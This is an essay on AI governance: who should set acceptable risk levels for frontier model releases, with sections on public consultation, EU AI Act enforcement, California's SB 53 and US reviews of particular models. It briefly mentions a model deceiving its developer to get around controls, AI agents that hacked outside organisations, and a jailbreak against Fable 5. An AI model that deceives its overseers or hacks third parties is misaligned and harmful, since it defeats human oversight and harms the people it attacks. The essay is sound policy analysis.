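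People who don't use Heron haven't revealed how much risk they would accept from it. A patient could show that she rejects the risk of an attack on her hospital only by staying away from hospitals. Starr's ratio is another reason not to assume that she would accept as much risk as users do. If a user would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from his own use of Heron, a ratio of 1,000 would put the acceptable risk from other people's use at 1 in 10 million. The ratio is a rough figure from the 1960s and doesn't establish a limit for AI, but it suggests that a developer who relies on usage could greatly overestimate the risk that non-users would accept.

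A poll can include non-users and ask them about risks that other people create. But the polls on pausing AI showed that answers depend heavily on the options offered. A clear majority wouldn't settle the question either, because a majority can impose an unfair risk on other people just as a company can. Suppose 60 percent of a country would accept Heron's risk, but the most likely attack would hit a region where 10 percent of the population lives. Everyone in that region could be among the 40 percent who object.

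### The argument for public input

If preferences alone can't settle what a developer may impose, there is still a question of who should decide. The case for involving the public goes roughly like this:

1. Releasing a frontier model imposes risk on people who don't use it.
2. How much of that risk is acceptable is partly a question of values.
3. People exposed to a risk have a claim to a say in such questions.
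4. Therefore, developers should not settle the acceptable level alone.

The conclusion is compatible with a regulator setting the limit, a citizens' panel advising on it, or a company setting a stricter limit of its own. It doesn't require a public vote on every model.

### Does a release impose risk on non-users?

Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others, and people buy cars without consulting the public. The first premise therefore needs a way to pick out the risks that matter. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the moral case for sharing a decision is stronger when it affects third parties who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. Its examples of such decisions include setting the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release.

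Heron's hacking ability meets all three conditions, but its tone mostly doesn't. Ovadya and colleagues agree that people should ideally make most choices about their own use of AI, but they would also consider letting the public decide on major changes to models that many people depend on economically or emotionally. GPT-4o's retirement could qualify, so the case for giving people a say applies to users as well as non-users.

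A developer might reply that its release adds little risk because a rival will soon release a similar model. This may be true in a particular case, and a panel should hear the evidence. But if five companies each reason this way, none of them takes responsibility for the total risk. The reply also depends on a prediction about competitors, made by a company that wants to release its model.

### Are experts better placed to decide?

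One objection to the second premise is that most people know little about AI, and someone who doesn't understand a risk may not be able to judge whether it is acceptable. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accept that many of those affected won't be experts. They suggest that people deliberate before giving their views, or that organisations with technical knowledge, such as advocacy groups and regulators, represent them. They also say that the first decision open to collective input is whether anyone should build and deploy a system at all.

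Experts could estimate the chance of an attack, and a panel of the public could say what chance is tolerable. Similarly, a surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it. The comparison is imperfect because the patient decides only for herself, while a panel would decide for millions of others.

The division also becomes harder when experts disagree. Suppose the panel will tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 500, and one team estimates Heron's risk at 1 in 100 while another estimates it at 1 in 1,000. These estimates fall on either side of the limit, so the panel would also have to say how cautious to be when estimates conflict, for example by requiring every credible estimate to fall below the limit. That choice is about values too, so the disagreement isn't a reason to leave the whole decision to the experts. It does give them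 considerable influence, though, because somebody has to decide which estimates are credible.

### Isn't that what elected governments are for?

People already have a say in public risks through the governments they elect. A legislature can compel every company to obey a limit, and voters can remove legislators but not the members of a panel chosen by a developer. On this view, companies should obey the law and leave democratic decisions about risk to governments.

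Ovadya and colleagues reply that government action is crucial but insufficient, because companies are closer to the relevant information and can act faster, and because some politicians want to concentrate their own power. They suggest developing new democratic methods in industry and then bringing them into government. Several of them work at the AI & Democracy Foundation, which promotes this approach, and two work at Meta, so they have a professional interest in it.

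An elected government, or a regulator answerable to one, seems better placed to set the final limit on a risk like Heron's, if it has the competence to do so, because a company can abandon its own consultation when acting on the results becomes expensive. But where no public body has set a limit, the developer sets one by default every time it releases a model, and a parliament that hasn't acted gives a hospital patient no influence over that decision.

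The public affected by a model also spans many countries. The American government answers to Americans, but attackers could use an American model against a hospital in Kenya. Ovadya and colleagues favour deliberative processes partly because organisers can run them at any scale, including globally. A global panel of 100 people chosen in proportion to population would have about four Americans. American voters and their government might well object to such a panel having the final say over an American company. It might be more realistic for national regulators to set limits and for a global panel to advise them on risks that cross borders. People in countries with little power over AI companies would still have less influence than their exposure seems to justify.

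### Can the public decide without secrets or delays?

Even someone who accepts all three premises might doubt that developers can act on the conclusion. Detailed evidence about a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker, and companies have trade secrets to protect.

Most of what a panel needs to set a limit isn't secret, though. It needs to know what kind of harm is possible, who would suffer it, how likely it is and what the safeguards would cost. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want companies to publish models of how harm could occur, with the dangerous details removed. They found that xAI had described five steps in the design of a chemical or biological weapon, and that Meta had published threat scenarios such as an automated break-in at a well-protected company. So developers can explain a good deal about a risk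 without publishing instructions. But checking whether a particular model stays within the limit may require inspectors with confidential access.

Speed is less of a problem if the public sets the risk limit before a company has a model ready to launch. An aviation regulator doesn't need a new debate about the acceptable crash rate each time a manufacturer finishes an aircraft. AI changes faster than aircraft, so an AI risk limit would need regular review, perhaps every year or two.

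Competition is a harder problem, because a developer that binds itself to a strict public limit may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may worry about falling behind its rivals. Ovadya and colleagues answer that democratic processes needn't be slow and that better rules might speed up innovation. The second claim is optimistic. If a country set the same limit for all its companies, none would be at a disadvantage to the others, but foreign competitors could still benefit. How much risk to accept to stay ahead of those competitors is partly a question of values, and developers have a stake in the answer.

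### What developers' frameworks say about consultation

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether developers "engage in public consultations or seek guidance from regulators where available" when they set their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. To score well, a framework needs a structured process for seeking public input and conditions under which the company must consult regulators. A framework scores 0 percent if it doesn't mention the subject and 10 percent if it barely acknowledges it.

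| Company | Consultation on risk tolerance | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 8% |

Google DeepMind received its 10 percent for saying that research and information from industry forums would inform its thresholds. Neither is public consultation, so it did no better than the others on that half of the criterion.

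The overall scores barely reflect consultation, because this criterion makes up less than 1 percent of the total. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which might matter for the overall ranking but can't have helped G42 on this criterion.

These scores are based only on the companies' written frameworks, and a company may consult people without having promised to. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But neither Anthropic's constitution experiment nor OpenAI's Model Spec consultation dealt with risk tolerance.

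A more basic obstacle to consultation is that none of the 12 frameworks stated a risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, a much higher bar than the one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. But it didn't specify what chance of such harm the company would accept. A panel can't judge whether a company's limit is too high if the company hasn't stated one. None of the companies explained any departure from the risk norms of other industries, either.

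Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for panels that would help set the criteria for acceptable risk, but find that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) also found too few ways for the communities most affected by AI harms to take part, in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, their summary of a meeting of more than 45 specialists.

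### From advice to binding control

A company that says it has involved the public might mean that it read some survey answers or that it gave the public a veto. The Democracy Levels framework grades how much power a decision-maker has handed over. Ovadya and colleagues modelled it partly on the scale for self-driving cars. The examples below apply the framework to Heron's hacking ability.

| Level | What happens | Example |
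|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone | Executives choose who gets access |
| L1 | The public advises when the company asks | A panel recommends helping hospitals, and executives decide what that means |
| L2 | The public writes a decision that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance | A panel writes the access rules, which the company can veto only on stated grounds |
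| L3 | The public's decision is binding if it is feasible | Hospitals must get access three months early |
| L4 | A set condition automatically starts a binding process | Every model that reaches the top cyber tier goes to a panel |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also control when and how these processes take place | A representative council can change the trigger or the panel's rules |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's constitution experiment at about L1, because the company interpreted the public's statements and chose what to do with them. It could have reached L2 by fixing in advance how it would edit the statements and the grounds for rejecting them. By the same standard, OpenAI's Model Spec consultation was at L1. Under the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the companies are at L0 for decisions about acceptable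 risk.

Meta has given outsiders more power, but over content moderation. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which counts as L4, though its broader policy opinions are only advisory. Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, so a body can score highly on power without being very democratic. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only advise.

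Giving a public panel more power isn't always better. If its members are uninformed, unrepresentative or under pressure from lobbyists, a binding process can commit the company to a bad decision. Ovadya and colleagues recommend checking the quality of the process and whether the company can legally bind itself before giving the panel more power. They also allow for temporary commitments, such as a rule that binds a company for two years.

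For models with dangerous abilities, a developer could agree to stop a release if a panel refuses it, but remain free to hold the model back if the panel approves. A badly informed panel could then deprive people of a useful model but couldn't force a dangerous one on them. That loss might still be serious, for example if hospitals needed Heron to find their own security flaws, so the panel should also be able to approve limited access.

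### When consultation only lends legitimacy

Critics of participation have particular reason to worry about L1. A company can choose the question, collect the answers, ignore the inconvenient ones and announce that it listened to the public. People who took part may have less influence than before, because their participation makes the decision harder to criticise. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who warn of "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for reflecting many people's values do not change the underlying imbalance of power.

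The case Ovadya and colleagues make to companies partly confirms this worry. They argue that sharing some decisions can cost a company much less than complying with regulation later, being broken up under competition law, or losing the public's trust. That may persuade executives, but it also suggests why a company might want to appear to give the public control while giving up little of it. If a consultation helped prevent a law setting a binding limit, the public could end up with less control than it would have had otherwise.

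Advice can still be useful. OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec after consulting people, and a panel may notice a group that the developer had forgotten. Advisory panels also let organisers find faults in the process before a binding decision depends on it. Ovadya and colleagues think that taking on too much at once can backfire. This is a fair reason to begin with advice, but it doesn't justify keeping panels advisory for years.

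Outsiders can test whether advice matters by looking at what a company does when following it would go against the company's interests. Suppose Heron's developer gives an independent body a sealed copy of its release plan before a panel meets. If the plan was to release the hacking ability to everyone in March, and the developer instead gives hospitals a three-month head start after the panel asks for it, the panel probably had some influence. If the final decision always matches the sealed plan, the public hasn't changed any decisions, even if the company has learned how to explain them.

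## How regulators gather and weigh public input

Governments can ask for the public's views when they write general rules, such as which tests every frontier model must pass, or when they decide what to do about a particular model. The public usually has more say over the rules. When the EU and US governments examined particular models in 2026, they dealt mainly with the companies that built them.

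### How agencies weigh comments

American agencies normally make binding rules through a process called notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft, anyone can comment by a deadline, and the agency then publishes the final rule with its reasons. A court can overturn the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection.

The content of public comments matters much more than their number. Suppose an agency proposes giving hospitals access to any model like Heron 30 days before the public. Heron's fans send 50,000 identical emails asking for no delay, and one hospital group sends records showing that its urgent security repairs take 80 days on average. The hospital group's records give the agency a reason to reconsider the 30-day period. The emails show that many people dislike waiting, but repeating an argument 50,000 times doesn't make it stronger. If 200 hospitals each sent their own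 repair times, the number of letters would matter because each would add evidence.

Public comments narrowed an American rule on AI in healthcare. In 2023, the federal office for health information technology proposed requiring makers of certified medical-record software to give users information about how predictive AI tools were developed and tested. The draft covered tools that came with the software and tools that the software connected to. Commenters objected to making software companies responsible for other companies' tools, and the final rule covers only tools that a software maker supplies as part of its product.

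Weighing comments by their content makes it harder to sway a regulator with an organised campaign or thousands of chatbot-written letters. But it favours people who have data and lawyers, and many of them work for the companies the rule will bind. It also works badly for questions of value. A patient might write that she wouldn't accept a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack on her hospital. An agency looking for new evidence may find nothing to use in her letter, although her view is relevant. A citizens' panel is better suited to judging how much risk is acceptable.

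### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, its term for large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting say in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they worked through several rounds of feedback from companies, civil society and independent specialists, which gave outsiders a chance to influence the general rules.

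Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. Signatories commit to whatever the Code says they "will" do, and other companies must show that they meet the law in another way. Most of the Code's methods for involving the public are only examples, so even signatories don't have to use them.

| Part of the Code | What a signatory undertakes to do | What it can choose |
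|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.1 | Gather general information about each risk | Whether to use lay interviews, surveys or community consultations |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitor the model after release | Whether to use user feedback, reporting channels or public leaderboards |
| Commitment 4 | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | The criteria for acceptable risk, within limits |
| Measure 1.1 | State whether and how outside input influences its decisions | Whether to seek any |
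| Measure 7.2 | Tell the regulator whether outside input informed the decision on this model | Whether to seek any |

Measure 3.1 could bring in people who have never used a model. One of its examples is consulting communities about how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. A developer can use other methods if they suit the risk. It might reasonably consult only experts about biological weapons, but it would struggle to understand manipulation without talking to people a chatbot might manipulate. Because the measure concerns information that isn't tied to one model, the developer could consult people months before a launch.

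Measure 3.5 requires signatories to consider monitoring methods such as bug bounties and regular discussions with affected groups. For systemic risk, a leaderboard like Arena's Alignment Index would be more useful than one based on votes. The Code's rules on specialist input are stricter, and signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to a model unless it is about as safe as one already assessed. They also can't retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow the Code's conditions.

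Commitment 4 connects this evidence to the release decision. The company sets criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, and may proceed only if the model meets them. Otherwise it must reduce the risk, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company must consider the evidence it gathered, so interviews showing that Heron manipulates lonely people could help stop its release. A survey showing that users love Heron would have no obvious place in the test, which doesn't mention benefits or demand. The Code also lists the number of a model's users among the possible sources of risk.

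Measures 1.1 and 7.2 only require signatories to disclose outside input, which could be a request from a government or advice from a citizens' panel. A signatory that consulted nobody could comply by saying so. The public may not see this disclosure, because signatories must publish summaries of their model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Those summaries must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but they don't have to explain whose views influenced the decision.

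### What enforcement has shown since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with technical discussions and may use these powers if the discussions aren't enough.

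The Office has limited staff for this work. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new enforcement team at 38 people, but those who led the Code's drafting had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the first months of enforcement would affect whether companies treated the Code as a serious framework or a "voluntary gesture".

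The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had reportedly volunteered documents that the Office found insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act, which exempts research, applies to models in testing.

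These requests suggest that the Office takes the duty to monitor models seriously. Virkkunen didn't list public consultation as a topic, although questions about monitoring could cover how companies handle user reports.

The European Commission has also opened three routes for outsiders to report breaches (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

| Route | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
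|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches involving AI products that the Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on another company's model | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to AI providers | Possible breaches of the Act | Yes |

If a Heron user thinks the chatbot manipulated her in a way the AI Act bans, she can report it through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. But she can't use the tool to complain that the developer released Heron without properly assessing the risk of cyberattacks, because it excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models.

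A business that builds on Heron can make that complaint, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but it may not want to because it depends on the supplier it would be accusing. The complaint goes into a file that the supplier can read and that the Commission keeps for ten years after closing the case, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A hospital patient who has nothing to lose by complaining has no equivalent route.

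### Reporting an incident in California

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public as well as from developers. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential online portal for these reports. A report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model.

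Giving those reasons may be the hardest part. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law's threshold for such a risk is close to OpenAI's (50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident), but it also counts serious injuries.
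- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

If Heron told someone to double her medicine and she ended up in hospital, the event probably wouldn't qualify, because bad advice isn't loss of control of a model. Members of the public would also rarely see a model deceive its developer. Employees might, and the law separately protects some of them when they report serious dangers.

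California officials must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will affect how the state manages AI risk for years.

From January 2027, California must produce anonymised totals each year, but only for incidents it has reviewed. The totals could therefore leave out reports from the public that nobody reviewed. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so until the state publishes its totals, outsiders can't judge how much people use the portal or whether their reports have any effect.

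The Hugging Face break-in showed how narrow the definition is. The state said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Companies can comment on the general rules as well as report incidents. The law also requires the state's technology department to consider input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies when it recommends changes to certain definitions, such as which models the law covers. The examples don't include patients, consumers or the general public.

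The publication requirements may be more useful to outsiders than the portal. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and a way for people to contact the company. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation doesn't establish a breach, and only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But an outside group could check for the documents because the law requires them to be public.

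### The US reviews of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The federal government began reviewing particular models before it finished writing its general procedure. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. The order also set up classified benchmarks to determine which models the process would cover (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*). Companies could give the government early access for up to 30 days before a wider release.

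On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model based on Mythos 5 but with more safeguards. Mythos 5 was available only to trusted organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using either model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software flaws. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone.

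Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it offered attackers no more help than other publicly available models did. It then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide on 1 July. Only some American organisations got Mythos 5 back.

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI began a preview with a small group of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI shared the customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI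 said the most capable version, Sol, had not reached the Critical level in the company's own framework. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July.

The White House announced its finished framework in early August but classified the process itself. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had already reviewed a draft. The government therefore consulted outsiders on its general rules, but those outsiders were the companies whose models it would review.

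Coleman describes no public hearing or comment period at any stage. Ordinary users had no formal chance to object when they lost access to Fable 5 and waited for GPT-5.6, and neither did people who might have wanted longer delays. Amazon's warning, however, shows that outside evidence could have a large effect if it came from a company officials would listen to. An independent researcher who found the same jailbreak might have had more trouble reaching the Commerce Department.

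A consultation might also have questioned why the framework excludes models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them after release. The government may have had good reasons, such as the difficulty of reviewing so many models, but a normal rule-making process would have required it to explain them.

### Should security reviews be secret?

Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that the government could decide who gets market access without published criteria or any appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) points to a TechCrunch article on the same lack of transparency, published the day GPT-5.6 became generally available.

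Secret standards can hurt companies as well as the public. Anthropic believed that other available models gave attackers as much help as Fable 5. If so, the government may have treated similar models differently, but outsiders couldn't check without knowing the government's standard. Anthropic asked for a "shared industry framework" for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases.

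There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the process secret. Publishing a jailbreak before Anthropic had fixed it would have helped attackers, and publishing the exact tests could have helped developers train models to pass them. A source told Axios that the government wanted to be sure models like GPT-5.6 had adequate safeguards because they were so powerful.

Time was also short. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13. A 30-day comment period would have kept both models from the public for longer, even if nobody had found another problem.

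These arguments justify keeping dangerous details secret and deciding quickly in an emergency, but not hiding who decides, what level of risk is too high or how a company can appeal. An independent panel with security clearance could hear appeals in private. Once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak, the government could have published a short explanation of the danger and why it considered the new safeguards sufficient, without describing the attack.

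Lack of time is also a weaker excuse for the framework than for the individual reviews. The government spent about two months on the framework, which was long enough to hold a short comment period on an unclassified summary.

### What a federal law could add

Notice and comment applies to binding rules, so a government can often avoid it by making a process voluntary. Congress could close this gap by requiring consultation on the standards for reviewing models, whether or not those standards are binding.

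OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law in June 2026, arguing that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development. Under its plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would have to evaluate advanced models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by the deadline.

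Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI's plan leaves out notice and comment. This is a serious omission because the plan relies on democratic control. CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests, and Khan warns that without open consultation, regulators could serve those companies. Most experts who know how to test a frontier model work for its developers, so CAISI probably needs their help, but other people should be able to see and challenge the methods they develop.

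The plan does more to make companies explain themselves. They would publish reports on how they assess severe risks and decide whether to deploy a model. But Khan notes that a company would write its own safety framework, report on it and choose what to redact. Khan suggests giving a regulator the full version in confidence and having someone settle disputes about redactions. This would help the public trust a summary that has to leave out dangerous details.

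Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests. Officials could then stop a dangerous model, but they could also keep a safe one off the market by mistake or for political reasons. A law that grants this power should therefore require the government to consult the public on its criteria, publish them in advance, and give its reasons soon after each decision.
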